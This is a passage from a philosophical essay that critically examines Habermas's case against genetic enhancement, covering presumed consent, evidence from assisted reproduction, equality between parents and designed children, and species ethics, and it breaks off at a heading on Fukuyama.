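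This is logically fair, because one wrong does not license another, but it weakens the contrast he began with. A child can no more contest some kinds of upbringing than she can contest a gene, so the difference between upbringing and genetic editing becomes one of degree. People also accept some irrevocable influences. Parents choose their child's first language without asking her. The choice affects which jobs and friendships will come easily to her, and she can never have a different first language. Yet nobody supposes that a woman brought up speaking Welsh shares the authorship of her life with her parents. If Habermas wants to condemn the violin drills but not the choice of Welsh, he presumably has to say that the drills aim at one particular life while a language is useful in many. He would then have to explain why parents may not edit for abilities that are useful in nearly every life.

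### Presumed consent and general-purpose abilities

A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient assumes that she would consent if she could. Habermas thinks a geneticist may make the same assumption about an embryo when the aim is to prevent an evil that is "unquestionably extreme and likely to be rejected by all". The child can later confirm that she is glad of the edit. In his view, this presumed consent makes the edit something a doctor does for a person rather than something parents do with an object. It also gives him a principle for separating therapy from enhancement, which the usual definitions of disease do not, although he expects people to keep arguing about how to apply it.

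The principle may also allow more than he intends. He says that very general goals, such as a stronger immune system or a longer life, are consistent with healing. But if parents may presume their daughter would consent to a stronger immune system, it is not obvious why they may not presume the same about a better memory.

This is close to an objection that Habermas attributes to the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who sees no reason to expect anyone to regret having more intelligence, memory or bodily strength. Habermas agrees that an edit is less likely to push a child into a particular identity if it enhances a general ability. He even says that his objection works only if the chosen genes narrow the range of lives open to her. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that it doesn't matter how much effect the genes have, so long as she knows about them. If the genes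 must narrow her options, the objection doesn't apply to an edit that widens them.

His main reply is that parents can't know which abilities will give a child more options in life. Being unable to forget can be a curse, and a very intelligent child may become relentlessly ambitious or suffer from other people's envy. He even says parents can't know whether a mild physical handicap might prove an advantage.

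Pugh answers that parents never have that kind of certainty. They read bedtime stories to their children because this will probably help the children learn to read, although the stories could conceivably make some child deeply melancholy. In a 2000 book, Buchanan and three co-authors called traits that are valuable in nearly any plan of life "general-purpose means", and gave memory as an example. We also have plenty of evidence about how people with good memories fare. This seems to refute decisively the claim that parents are too ignorant to choose. Habermas's scepticism also weakens the case for his own exception, since anyone who doubts that parents can tell whether a handicap is bad for a child should also hesitate to presume the child's consent to its removal. He can reduce this problem by limiting the exception to extreme evils, about which there is little doubt, but then it should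 no longer cover the stronger immune system.

Harris, a prominent defender of enhancement, contributes less to this dispute than one might expect. In the remark that Pugh quotes, he attributes Habermas's arguments to a "bamboozled mind", which is an insult and doesn't rebut any of their premises. Harris makes a better point in an essay on gene therapy that Habermas cites in his notes, where he says we need an account of disability that we can apply to embryos, newborns and unconscious people without waiting for them to ratify it. If we had such an account, we could justify treating an embryo by the harm the treatment prevents, and presuming consent would add little. A liberal critic could then argue that a large benefit justifies an edit in the same way. Habermas's best response is that people agree far more about what is terrible than about what is good. This is a sound reason to distrust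 parents who want to edit for docility or fame, but it is less convincing when they want to improve memory, since hardly anyone wants a worse memory.

### Reversible and concealed changes

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin tested the argument by changing the example, first supposing that the girl could painlessly undo the edit. Habermas accepts that his objection would then no longer apply. An edit that is irreversible today might be reversible in thirty years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that later generations will have better technology than their designers and so will be able to thwart their designs. But Pugh points out that a child would probably have to wait years before anyone treated her consent as valid, and that she might find it hard to tell her parents she hates something they spent a lot of money on.

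Habermas's answer to Dworkin also helps him respond to a charge that Fenton takes from the German philosopher Kurt Bayertz. On Bayertz's account, the modern idea of individual freedom grew out of a view of human nature as open, with no moral commitments built into it, so treating human nature as fixed and protected would restrict freedom in every area of life. But Habermas doesn't object to reversible edits or to adults altering themselves, so he is restricting what parents may do to somebody else rather than protecting a fixed human nature.

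Dworkin also supposed that the girl never finds out. This case is more awkward, because Habermas locates the injury in her awareness of what her parents did. He refuses to say that an edit could injure her unconscious, or some part of her body below the level of awareness. He replies instead that parents may not conceal such an important fact about someone's life, just as they may not conceal who her parents are, and that doing so would add deception to the original interference. That is a good reason not to hide the edit. It doesn't show that the edit itself harmed her if the secret never came out. (Dworkin's further case, an edit so extensive that it settles who the person is, raises different questions.)

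Elsewhere in the postscript, Habermas describes the designer as invading a protected core of the future person, which sounds like a wrong that parents could commit even if the girl never suffered from it. He doesn't choose clearly between these positions. If the wrong is damage to her sense of herself, it depends on how edited people feel, and many may feel fine. Otherwise, he has to explain what the wrong is without relying on the troubled adolescent who appears throughout the book.

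### Evidence from assisted reproduction

The twins whose embryos He Jiankui edited are still children, as are the oldest people born after polygenic screening, so nobody can yet ask them as adults how they feel about it. The closest evidence concerns people who grew up knowing some other unusual fact about how they came to exist.

The psychologist Susan Golombok and her colleagues at Cambridge have followed one such group since about 2000. The children were born through egg donation, sperm donation or surrogacy, so they lack a genetic or gestational link to at least one parent. The team assessed them at ages 1, 2, 3, 7, 10 and 14. *A Longitudinal Study of Families Formed Through Third-Party Assisted Reproduction* (Golombok, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports on them at age 20. The researchers gave standardised interviews and questionnaires to mothers and young adults in 65 assisted-reproduction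 families (26 sperm donation, 22 surrogacy and 17 egg donation) and in 52 families who had conceived without help.

They had expected to find more problems in the assisted-reproduction families, partly because people of that age often become more curious about their biological origins. They found no difference between the two groups in the mothers' or young adults' psychological well-being, or in the quality of family relationships. Among the donor families, mothers who had used donated eggs reported less positive family relationships than mothers who had used donated sperm, while young adults conceived with donated sperm reported poorer family communication than those conceived with donated eggs.

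The timing of disclosure also seemed to matter. Young adults who had learned about their origins before the age of seven had less negative relationships with their mothers, and those mothers were less anxious and depressed. This fits Habermas's advice against concealment, although families that talk early may also differ in other ways. One sign of the kind of trouble he fears appeared at age seven, when the children born through surrogacy had more psychological problems than the others. The researchers attributed this to the children facing questions of identity unusually early, and the difference had gone by age ten.

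These results should lower our confidence in armchair predictions. On the whole, children who lack a biological tie to a parent have not suffered for it, although it once seemed plausible that they would, and there were theories from evolutionary psychology to explain why. The prediction that edited children will feel alienated from their bodies is similar, and it has less research behind it.

But the evidence bears on Habermas's argument only indirectly. These parents used a donor or surrogate to have a child, not to write a talent into her genome in the hope that she would use it. Habermas thinks the child would find that hope oppressive. Golombok explained her results, in a statement from the University of Cambridge, by saying that really wanting children "seems to trump everything". Habermas is worried about parents who want a particular kind of child, which may be very different from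 wanting a child.

The measurements are also limited. Well-being, anxiety and family relationships are all relevant, but a woman could score well on each and still feel that her life was partly her parents' project. Habermas claims that some people will be alienated, and a small study can't rule that out. Even if young adults from all 65 families had said that they felt like the authors of their own lives, the true rate of alienation in such families could still be as high as 4.5%, by the usual 95% standard.

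Morar relies on similar evidence, including research on parents who use embryo testing to choose a child's sex for no medical reason, and thinks it counts against the psychological effects Habermas expects. Sex selection is a closer comparison than egg donation because the parents choose a trait. But Morar concedes that clinics in these cases select an embryo without altering its genes, and that nobody knows whether altering them would affect the resulting person differently.

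### Wienmeister's defence

Wienmeister argues that most of this research addresses a question Habermas was not asking. In an earlier essay, he had distinguished three senses of "What should I do?" Someone may be asking how to achieve a goal she already has, what would be just when people's interests conflict, or which goals are worth having, given who she is and who she would like to be. Habermas calls only the last kind of question "ethical." Wienmeister says that critics such as Fenton and Morar read him in an "instrumentalist" way. They take him to claim that editing will cause certain psychological effects, and then look for evidence that it won't. She thinks he is better understood as asking an ethical question, which is whether people who value authorship of their own lives want to become people who choose their children's traits.

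Most people would refuse to read a friend's diary because they don't want to treat a friend that way, without first trying to predict whether the friend would be upset. Someone could feel the same about designing a daughter, and no study of happy edited adults would show that feeling to be mistaken.

Wienmeister's reading has good textual support. Habermas objects to the purposes people might use editing for, not to the technique. He also says that the important change comes from the fact that the parents chose, however much or little the genes achieve. But much of what he writes about alienated adolescents looks like prediction, and Wienmeister allows that some passages invite the reading she rejects. At one point he calls the contingency of our genes a necessary condition of being able to be oneself.

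Wienmeister acknowledges that her defence weakens Habermas's case against enhancement. Habermas says that editing is worse than upbringing because a child cannot undo it. To keep that contrast, he must explain how an irreversible biological change affects a person's self-understanding, which brings back the speculation about causes that the ethical reading was meant to avoid. Without the contrast, he can rely only on presumed consent to distinguish acceptable edits from unacceptable ones. But a community might conclude, after proper discussion, that a better memory is part of a good life and that any future child would agree. Enhancing memory would then be permissible by his own standard. Wienmeister concludes that he has no compelling argument against enhancement.

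Habermas says he is offering guidance that counsels caution, not a conclusive moral argument. Yet he also wants the law to stop liberal eugenics from becoming normal, and he takes seriously a legal right to a genome free from artificial intervention. Parents who see themselves differently could fairly ask why other people's self-understanding should decide what is legal. The ethical reading protects Habermas from the psychologists' objections, but it gives him better grounds for advising parents against enhancement than for forbidding it.

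## Equality between the designer and the designed

Even if the girl with the edited memory becomes a scholar after all and never doubts that her life is her own, Habermas would still object to what her parents did. His second argument is about her relationship to them. In his postscript, he separates the worry that edited people might stop seeing themselves as sole authors of their lives from the worry that they might stop seeing themselves as the equals by birth of earlier generations.

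### Changing places

Habermas thinks the oppression and exploitation in real societies scandalise us only because we know that things could be different. A servant and her employer could in principle have each other's jobs. He concludes that moral equality rests on an assumption of reversibility, meaning that nobody's dependence on another person may be permanent. Mendieta (2002), in *El debate sobre el futuro de la especie humana*, traces this requirement to Habermas's view that respect protects people only if they give it to one another on the same terms, and that someone at other people's disposal has lost that protection.

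Genetic design violates the assumption. The girl's parents chose some of her traits. She can interpret what they wanted for her, but she can't revise it or ever choose their traits in return. As Habermas puts it, the product cannot "draw up a design for its designer". He concludes that design creates a kind of relationship foreign to a community of free and equal persons.

Habermas thinks a designed person is unequal because she depends on a choice that another member of the community made. Depending on a genome can't be what makes her unequal, since everyone depends on one. Dependence on God does not raise the problem either, because believers do not think they are God's equals.

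Habermas argues that ordinary parents, unlike designers, do not break the assumption, even though no child can beget her own parents. First, children outgrow their social dependence. A daughter who once needed permission to stay out late may later have to decide where her confused father will live. Second, although she never outgrows the fact that her parents begot her, that fact concerns only her existence and fixes none of her qualities. She could reproach them for having had her at all, which he calls a "curiously abstract" reproach, but not for having made her one sort of person rather than another.

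Habermas fears that the edited girl will have every right that other people have and still not feel that she fully belongs. He compares the moral community to an association whose members have rights, so a person has to belong before she can exercise any of them. He doesn't predict that people will look down on edited children. He agrees with Birnbacher, who pointed to the adults who began life as test-tube babies and argued that a society used to genetic design could recognise even clones as free and equal. Habermas also denies that the parents violate their daughter's rights, because he doesn't think an embryo has full basic rights yet.

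### Voting on permitted designs

Habermas rejects the idea that a parliament could answer the objection that two people decided for a third. Citizens would agree on a law about which edits to allow, and at eighteen the girl would join them as one of its authors. He argues that such a law would be either "too strong or too weak".

If the law required parents to edit their children's genes for better memory, it would bind everyone to a collective goal that goes beyond preventing evils everyone agrees on. Habermas thinks a constitution that leaves citizens free to live in their own way can't permit this. If the law only allowed the edit, the parents would still choose it for their own reasons and be responsible for it, and their daughter might still find that it had narrowed her life.

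His objection to compulsion seems too sweeping. Democracies make parents send their children to school for reasons that go well beyond preventing extreme evils, and hardly anyone thinks this is unconstitutional. His argument about permission is stronger. At eighteen the girl can vote to repeal the law, which may spare other children but won't undo her own edit.

Mendieta draws on the philosophers John Rawls and Peter Singer to argue that someone who accepts Habermas's theory of democracy need not reject embryo testing or genetic engineering. One way to make this case is to ask, as Rawls did, which rules people would accept if they didn't know their own place in society. If they also didn't know which generation they belonged to, they would have to consider a law on genetic editing both as possible designers and as possible products of design, which is about as close as anyone could come to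 exchanging those roles. They would surely forbid edits that make people docile, but they might well allow edits that improve memory.

Fenton has a different worry about voting, directed mainly at Annas and Fukuyama, who both think genetic engineering is wrong in itself but want the public to decide whether to allow it. She objects that a vote can't make a wrong act right, and that voters who want better memories and more resistance to disease may not vote as Annas and Fukuyama expect. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Habermas. He expects legislators to argue about which diseases genetic engineering may be used to treat, but he doesn't think a majority could make enhancement acceptable.

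### Permanent effects and present power

The premise that equality requires reversible dependence is hard to defend. Parents each give their child half of their genes, and they shape her schooling and first language, but she can't do the same to them. These influences are permanent and run almost entirely one way. They also shape her qualities, so ordinary parents do much more than cause her to exist. Habermas would reply that she can answer back while her parents are raising her. But that reply belongs to his argument about authorship and has little to do with whether she and her parents could change places.

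If her parents had paid for a yearly injection to keep her memory sharp instead of editing her, they could stop paying whenever she displeased them. This arrangement would be reversible, since she might grow rich, buy her own injections and end up paying for theirs. Yet it would threaten her equality far more than the edit does, because her parents could use the injections to make her obey, while the edit, once done, gives them no further power over her. Equality seems to depend on the power people have over one another now, and irreversibility is a poor guide to that power.

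A girl whose doctors corrected a lethal mutation when she was an embryo can't exchange places with them either, yet Habermas allows this therapy because they could presume her consent. But then enhancement is wrong because consent can't be presumed, and the fixed roles add little. The symmetry argument therefore relies on the same principle as the argument about authorship, and it faces the same problem with general-purpose abilities such as memory.

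Habermas's contrast between existence and qualities also gives an odd result for embryo selection. Parents who pick one embryo out of eight for its high score decide which child will exist without changing any child's qualities, so the contrast puts them in the same group as ordinary parents. Habermas is still suspicious of selection, because he thinks parents who create embryos on condition that they pass a test are already judging human beings by their quality. That may be a fair criticism of the parents' attitude, but it is separate from his argument about exchanging roles.

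Fenton argues that equal rights are enough for moral equality between the designer and the designed. Parents and children are already unequal, she says, as are many other people who deal with one another. Human rights are meant to secure equal dignity despite such inequalities, which they leave in place. An edited person or a clone would still have a mind of her own and could object to how things are, so Fenton sees no reason why such a person couldn't address her makers as moral equals.

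This answers the claim that design makes equality impossible. It is less convincing as a full account of equality, since two people can have identical rights and still have an unequal relationship. Habermas makes a related complaint that American liberals watch for abuses of state power but pay too little attention to the power private people have over one another. He is right that such power matters, but he needs to explain better what the parents' power consists in.

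### Unequal choice at the start

The philosopher Anca Gheaus defends equality between parents and children without requiring that their roles be reversible. In *Parental enhancement and symmetry of power in the parent–child relationship* (2016), she argues that because children have the same moral status as adults, parents should make their relationship with a child as equal as they can. Parents may have more power than the child only where this is necessary to give her what justice entitles her to, or to teach her what morality requires. So a mother may overrule her four-year-old about medicine, but she may not put a child through hormone treatment just because she would rather have a basketball player than a runner.

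Power in a relationship depends partly on how freely each side entered it. Parents can usually choose whether to have a child, but a child can't be given a similar choice. Until recently, however, neither side could choose *whom* they would get. Genetic editing gives some of that choice to the parents only.

Gheaus compares this to arranged marriage. Alexis and Eirian live in a society where families arrange every marriage, and neither may refuse to marry. If the families also choose the partners, the two are at least in the same position. But if Eirian hears about several candidates and picks Alexis, who gets no such choice, their marriage is less equal in one respect, even if they have the same rights and duties once married.

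This is a better argument than Habermas's. It allows parents to prevent disease, because a child is entitled to reasonable health, and it doesn't depend on predicting how edited people will feel. It also applies to selection, because even a child who would not otherwise have existed can object to the relationship the choice put her in.

Gheaus can also explain why editing might be worse than education. Sorgner disagrees, and argues in *The Future of Education* (2015) that the two are structurally alike and that approving of one suggests approving of the other. In *Parental Genetic Shaping and Parental Environmental Shaping* (2016), Gheaus describes a humourless mother who tries to give her child a sense of humour. The child can show whether she likes this, and she changes her mother too, though less and at first without meaning to. An edit, by contrast, is made before the child has had any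 influence on anyone.

One objection is that an embryo has missed nothing, because embryos can't choose anything. Gheaus replies that the child will soon be able to make choices, and will still be living with a parent who had some choice about her when she had none about the parent. But the marriage is different, because Alexis could have chosen a partner and the obvious remedy is to let Alexis choose. The only way to make a child more equal to her parents is to take a choice away from them, which gives her nothing she can use. Gyngell and Browne (2024), in *Shaping children through genetic and environmental means*, similarly argue that extra inequality between parent and child is not necessarily bad, and that it isn't clear how a child benefits when her parents decline to use the technology.

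The argument has some strange consequences, which Gheaus accepts. It doesn't apply to a couple who edit an embryo and hand the baby to someone else to raise, because the people who raise the child chose none of her traits. If editing became routine, the argument would even give some reason to shuffle babies among prospective parents. It also counts against choosing a spouse for looks or intelligence in the hope that the children will inherit them, and against letting adoptive parents pick a child by her features.

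Gheaus is more hopeful than Habermas about public decisions. She thinks that if everyone agreed a genetic treatment was good for children, such as one that prevented tooth decay, the state should regulate it and make it available to all of them. Parents would then not make the choice. For other traits, she counts the unequal start as one consideration among several but does not say how much weight it should have. If an edit did a child a lot of good, the inequality seems fairly minor by comparison.

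### The adult who approves

By thirty-five, the same girl might be a historian who relies on her memory every day. She would refuse to have the edit undone, but it would still bother her that she had no say in it.

A daughter who welcomes her parents' genetic edit has little to complain of under the authorship argument. The symmetry argument still applies, because she can't change places with her parents even if she likes the result. Habermas could add that they had no right to count on her liking it. Someone who borrows a friend's savings without asking and doubles them has wronged the friend, even if the friend is delighted.

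But the borrower could have asked, and nobody can ask an embryo. New Humanist's *getting better all the time* argues against Habermas that children have no more say when their parents decide *not* to enhance them. *Existentialism and My 'Postwolf' Dachshund* (2025) points out that parents also choose medical treatment, schools and a religion for their children without working out whether the children would consent. Sometimes they do so even when the child objects. So the historian can't complain merely because she had no say.

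She can more reasonably complain that her parents had a choice. They could have accepted whatever child they got, as she had to accept her parents, but they chose not to. This is Gheaus's complaint, and it holds even if the historian approves of the result, because liking the result of an unequal choice doesn't make the choice equal. Her resentment isn't strange, either. Habermas quotes a passage in which Buchanan and his co-authors, who broadly favour liberal eugenics, grant that most people might feel differently about traits that came from their parents' values than about those that came from a natural lottery.

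If a woman approves of her parents' decision to edit her genes, her approval should still count in their favour. Habermas lets a patient's later approval confirm that therapy was right, so he can't ignore approval when the edit was an enhancement. Her approval would count for less if the edit helped cause it, since an adult whose parents had edited her for docility might approve of anything they did. An edit that gave her a good memory is unlikely to have that effect.

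The historian can ask her parents to justify the edit, and they owe her an answer. Equals normally ask this of each other, and the edit doesn't prevent it. If her parents refused to discuss it and told her to be grateful because they had paid for her memory, she would have a much stronger complaint about inequality, but it would be about how they were treating her at thirty-five.

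## Whether morality depends on how the species sees itself

When the historian asks her parents why they edited her genes, all three assume that people owe one another reasons. In his most ambitious argument, Habermas worries that if parents routinely designed their children, human beings might gradually stop seeing themselves as owing anyone reasons, and that by then nobody would care enough about morality to object. He calls reflection on this danger species ethics, which concerns how human beings should understand themselves as members of a species, as distinct from what they owe one another.

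### Moral and ethical questions

Habermas calls a question ethical when it is about who we are and want to be, so its answer can differ from one life or one country to the next. A moral question asks what is equally good for everyone, and he expects people who reason about it fairly to be able to agree. One example is whether a hospital may experiment on patients without telling them. Habermas regards the question of whether a country should punish the crimes of a former regime or try to forget them as ethical, because the answer depends on the country's history and on how its citizens see themselves.

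A liberal state settles moral questions by law and normally stays neutral on ethical ones. Its citizens disagree about God, family and success, and a law that enforced one group's answers would treat everyone else as less than equal. Habermas thinks philosophers should show the same restraint, and he agrees with Rawls that a just society lets people decide what to do with their lives. He takes the abortion debate as a warning, because one side describes the early embryo as a set of cells, the other describes it as a potential person with rights, and every attempt to find a description acceptable to both has failed.

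He admits that this restraint limits what a theory of justice can do. It can explain which rules are fair but not why anyone should want to be fair, so it has to rely on upbringing and political habits to produce citizens who do.

### Where neutrality runs out

Habermas thinks neutrality works because people with very different beliefs share a minimal picture of what human beings are. A Catholic may believe that God made people free and answerable to one another, while an atheist believes they are so without God, but both can accept equal rights. He thinks the great religions and the humanist traditions converge on this picture, in which people lead their own lives, respond to reasons and count as one another's equals. The state has never had to take sides on it because there was no serious alternative. Habermas argues that biotechnology now provides an alternative, so philosophers have to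 say whether the picture is worth keeping.

His reasoning is spread over several passages. Put together, it has seven steps:

1. People can take part in a morality of equal respect only if they see themselves as responsible for their own lives and see one another as equals by birth.
2. This self-understanding is not a moral rule. It is an ethical view of what human beings are, and it belongs to the whole species and not just to one culture.
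3. If parents routinely chose their children's traits, the self-understanding might wear away.
4. Morality alone can't judge a practice that would do this, because the practice changes the conditions under which moral judgements mean anything to people.
5. So we have to ask whether we want to go on being moral beings at all, which is an ethical question.
6. Life in a moral void would not be worth living.
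7. So we have reason to keep the self-understanding that morality needs, and to refuse practices that threaten it.

Step 3 relies on the arguments about authorship and equality, and anyone who rejects both of those has little reason to accept it.

In Habermas's moral void, people would feel no obligation or guilt, and they would neither reproach nor forgive one another. He describes it as "empty even of cynicism". A cynic knows what other people consider right and sneers at it, but nobody in the void would understand the sneer. Such a society might still function. Habermas asks why a complex society shouldn't drop its moral foundations and coordinate people's behaviour by other means, perhaps including biological ones, and he concedes that no argument from within morality can answer this question.

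His own answer, he says, "is not itself a moral argument". He thinks most of us have an impulse to prefer a life with moral feelings to a cold one without them, and his answer appeals to that impulse. As evidence, he points out that when religious worldviews lost their authority, most people went on treating moral judgements as right or wrong because they wanted to, and did not become cynics or relativists.

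Habermas also denies that moral rules are valid only because a particular picture of humanity supports them. He thinks good reasons support equal respect whatever people believe about themselves, but that those reasons won't motivate someone who no longer regards herself as answerable to reasons. He needs to separate validity from motivation because, if equal respect were valid only for people with a certain worldview, it couldn't settle disputes between people with different ones.

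### Judging the change in advance

Step 4 looks mistaken. Suppose an elected parliament debated a law to abolish elections. Democrats could condemn the law on purely democratic grounds before it passed, even though nobody could vote the government out afterwards. People who now believe in equal respect can likewise object, on moral grounds, to a practice that would leave their grandchildren unable to respect one another. The German philosopher Rainer Forst may have had something like this in mind. Habermas reports in a note that Forst tried to convince him that he, Habermas, was abandoning a morality of duties unnecessarily.

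Habermas could reply that moral condemnation begs the question against someone who asks why there should be morality. True, but parents who want a child with a better memory aren't asking that. They agree that they owe their child respect but deny that the edit is disrespectful. Gildersleeve and Crowden (2025) answer such parents more directly in *Genetic Enhancement, Technological Objectification, and Heidegger's Gelassenheit*, arguing that editing for enhancement objectifies what it alters, meaning that it treats it as a thing. If they are right, parents already have an ordinary moral reason to refrain, and we don't need the claim about the species.

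Habermas relies more on species ethics when no child will be born, as in research that destroys embryos. Nobody will grow up to resent such research, and he doesn't think an embryo has full rights. He worries instead that using embryos as laboratory material will get the public used to treating human life that way, and so make genetic design easier to accept. Britain is some evidence against this prediction, since it licenses embryo research but still bans edited pregnancies.

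The forecast of a moral void also seems too bleak. Roman aristocrats did not regard their slaves as equals by birth, yet they had obligations and friendships, and readily blamed people who behaved badly. If genetic design undermined the belief in equality, we should probably expect a morality of ranks rather than no morality. That would be terrible for the people at the bottom, but step 6 gives no reason against such a society, because it wouldn't be a moral void. The reason against it is that it would be unjust, which is a moral reason. Elsewhere Habermas describes what is at risk more narrowly, as "egalitarian universalism", the principle that everybody counts equally. This is a better description, since equal respect is much younger than morality and surely easier to lose.

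### Actual intervention and mere controllability

It isn't obvious how designing some children could change the way everybody sees themselves. Schäfer (2019), in *An ambiguity in Habermas's argument against liberal eugenics*, finds that Habermas wavers between two explanations. One is that the harm comes from intervention, when a person learns that somebody chose her traits. The other is that it comes from controllability, the mere fact that parents could have chosen, which also affects people whose parents left their genes alone.

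Habermas's text supports both explanations. The troubled adolescent fits the first, but Habermas also says that the element of chance in conception turns out to be essential "in the very moment we can master it", which suggests that the trouble starts before anyone has edited any genes.

The ambiguity weakens species ethics more than it weakens the argument about authorship. If only actual intervention is harmful, a country where parents edit one child in a thousand contains a few people with a possible grievance, and everyone else can go on as before. That would be a reason to protect the edited children, but it wouldn't show that the species was losing its understanding of itself. Mere controllability affects everyone, but even a ban might not remove it, since a woman with a poor memory would know that parliament could have allowed her parents to improve her memory.

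Habermas's best reply is that legislators who forbid all enhancement have no plan for any particular child. The woman may blame parliament for her memory, but parliament did not shape her body to fit its ambitions for her. This reply makes a ban coherent, but it also returns the argument to actual intervention, because the objection again depends on whether somebody's plan has shaped a particular person. Editing would then threaten the self-understanding of the species only if it became very common, or if unedited people started to see themselves differently because of their edited neighbours.

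The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Wienmeister discusses, points out that if enhancements kept improving, each group of edited children would be obsolete compared with the next. People who saw themselves as obsolete might well find it harder to believe that everyone is equal by birth.

### A contested view of the good

Habermas had described his principle of morality as a knife that separates questions of justice from questions about the good life. Kavoulakos, in *Ruptured formalism*, argues that species ethics breaks this rule, since justice now needs the support of one particular view of the good life. He also points out an apparent contradiction in Habermas, who says that different cultures have the same vision of what a human being is and, a few lines later, that such visions are of course plural.

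Kavoulakos finds the second statement obviously more plausible. He thinks the idea of free and equal persons who author their own lives belongs to modern societies, and that Habermas has presented this historical idea as a fact about the species. The historical record mostly supports him. Societies shaped by the great religions have kept slaves and enforced castes, often with their priests' approval.

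Liberals can object that if the picture is contested, a state that bans enhancement to protect it imposes one view of the good life on parents who don't share it, much as it would by banning contraception to protect a religious view of marriage. Daniel Henrich, another critic whom Wienmeister discusses, thinks that Habermas lacks a worked-out account of human nature or of the good life, so his defence of our present self-understanding is little more than a decision in its favour.

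A good answer to the complaint is that a liberal state can't be neutral about the conditions that make neutrality possible. It won't enforce a contract by which an adult sells herself into slavery, and it teaches children that other people have rights, even against their parents' wishes. These policies favour people who value freedom and equality, and few liberals object to them. If genetic design would stop citizens from seeing one another as equals, liberals should want to prevent it for the same reason. The fact that this self-understanding is modern is no reason against protecting it, since the abolition of slavery is modern too.

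Habermas could also point out that liberal states already protect human life in ways that nobody's rights require. He mentions the German state of Bremen, which changed its funeral law so that fetuses would go to anonymous collective graves in a cemetery and no longer count as "ethical garbage". But burying a fetus respectfully places very little burden on other people. A ban on enhancement would prevent parents from doing something that they believe will help their child, so it needs a better justification.

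The comparison with slavery supports a ban only if the danger is real. We know what slavery does to people, whereas Habermas describes what genetic design might do. A liberal can accept that the state should stop whatever destroys equal respect and still ask for evidence that memory edits would destroy it. On Wienmeister's ethical reading, Habermas would not need that evidence, but by his own account a neutral state normally may not enforce an ethical view against citizens who disagree.

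### Moss and the earlier Habermas

Habermas belongs to Critical Theory, a German tradition of social philosophy that draws on empirical research and aims to criticise societies as well as describe them. In *Contra Habermas and Towards a Critical Theory of Human Nature*, Moss (2006) argues that Habermas has abandoned this tradition. Moss traces a richer account of human beings back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder, who thought that humans can form themselves through language and culture because they are born weak and not adapted to any particular environment.

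Moss finds the same idea in Habermas's *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968), which describes a species that shapes itself by working, by reaching mutual understanding, and by freeing itself from constraints it discovers to be unnecessary. Habermas later studied how moral judgement develops as people grow up. In all this work, freedom is something people achieve. Moss complains that the book on genetics instead makes freedom depend on being born with an unaltered genetic endowment, and treats our self-understanding as already complete and needing only protection.

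He adds that Habermas's talk of genetic programming, if it persuades people, weakens the self-understanding Habermas wants to protect. If genes programmed people, whether by nature or in a clinic, nobody would be free to take over her inheritance and make something of it.

Moss also doubts that an edit could upset the balance between being a body and having one. A woman who could no longer use her body for her own purposes couldn't even speak, and a woman who did nothing but use it would have to operate her heartbeat and digestion on purpose. Habermas can't be afraid of either. (He could reply that he fears a change in how she regards her body, which is less drastic.)

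The charge that Habermas treats our self-understanding as a finished possession is only partly fair. He says in the book's opening essay that nobody is given the right self-understanding and that people can win it only "in a common endeavor". People can also guard something unfinished, as they do when they defend a free press they would like to improve. Moss's objection to the vocabulary is stronger. Even if Habermas is no genetic determinist, telling genetically edited people that they may feel programmed could help to make them feel that way.

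Moss would count an edit as an enhancement only if it made people more flexible in their development and more open to the world. An edit for docility would fail this test, while one that made lifelong learning easier might pass. Habermas could accept the test without giving up much of his earlier philosophy, and it would help species ethics distinguish objectionable edits from acceptable ones. He would then have little reason to oppose the learning edit on behalf of the species, since it would strengthen abilities that moral life depends on.

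### After Copernicus and Darwin

Habermas's comparison of genetic design to the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin counts against his fear for morality, since after both discoveries people went on keeping promises and blaming those who broke them. His essay "Faith and Knowledge" gives further reason to doubt that genetic design would be different. It argues that no discovery about the brain could replace our sense of ourselves as responsible agents, because scientists have to justify their claims to one another. If neuroscience can't dislodge that sense, it is hard to see how a genetic edit to memory could.

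Habermas can answer that Darwin gave people a theory, while genetic design would be a practice. People can believe that they descend from apes without treating their neighbours differently, but designing someone's genes is itself a way of treating that person. He says that hardly anybody openly attacks equal respect, so if it is lost, it will be through the "silent consequences" of practices people have got used to.

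Vilhjálmur Árnason's interpretation, which Wienmeister also reports, suggests how this might happen. Árnason takes Habermas to be defending public argument against the demands of the market, and warns against technical solutions to problems that call for politics or education. A school with a bullying problem can try to change how its pupils treat one another. If parents could instead buy emotional toughness for their next child, fewer people would bother to confront the bullies. A society that handled many of its conflicts this way might well get worse at giving and asking for reasons, even if no edited person ever felt alienated.

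This worry seems more plausible than the idea that edited people's doubts about themselves would make morality collapse. But it is a reason to be wary of particular uses, and it applies to sedatives too. Better memory, for example, doesn't replace a conversation anyone ought to be having. Moral practice has also survived religious wars and totalitarian governments, which threatened it far more directly than ambitious parents would.

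### What the argument would preserve

If the argument worked, it would protect moral life among beings who give one another reasons, provided none of them designs another, but it would not protect *Homo sapiens* as such. Habermas defines the moral community as those who can place one another under obligations, without reference to human DNA. He holds that animals benefit from our duties to them but aren't members, and that a newborn becomes a person in the full sense only by joining a community of speakers.

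Suppose our descendants, conceived in the ordinary way, evolved over half a million years into a species that could not have interbred with us. If they still argued, apologised and treated one another as equals, Habermas's argument would give us no reason to regret the change. Now suppose instead that parents chose their children's traits from a catalogue of variants already found in the population. Humans would remain the same species, but Habermas would still fear for what he cares about. *The biogenetical revolution of the Council of Europe*, an article on Europe's convention on biomedicine, likewise interprets him as trying to protect individuals by appealing to our shared knowledge that we belong to a species.

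Some of what he says does rely on biology. He counts comatose patients as participants in a human form of life, although they can't give reasons. He also describes morality as a response to the frailty of human bodies, and quotes Nussbaum's remark that our dignity is that of a mortal and vulnerable animal. Beings who could never be hurt or need help might have little use for morality as we know it. That could be a reason to keep some vulnerability, but hardly a reason to keep the present human lifespan or risk of heart disease.

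Habermas is also uneasy about a future that Buchanan and his co-authors describe, in which groups use genetic technology to develop in different directions until they no longer share one nature. He treats a common nature as the basis on which people have so far recognised one another. If recognition requires only the ability to give and respond to reasons, such groups could differ enormously and still form one moral community, though they might not in practice. A shared biology has never guaranteed recognition, since people have often refused it to others who merely looked or spoke differently. But losing that shared biology could easily make such refusals more common.

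## Human dignity and the basis of equal rights

Fukuyama thinks people's equal rights rest on their shared nature, which also helps them recognise one another as equals. If he is right, parents who redesign their children put the basis of everyone else's rights at risk, even if the children turn out well.

### Fukuyama's argument

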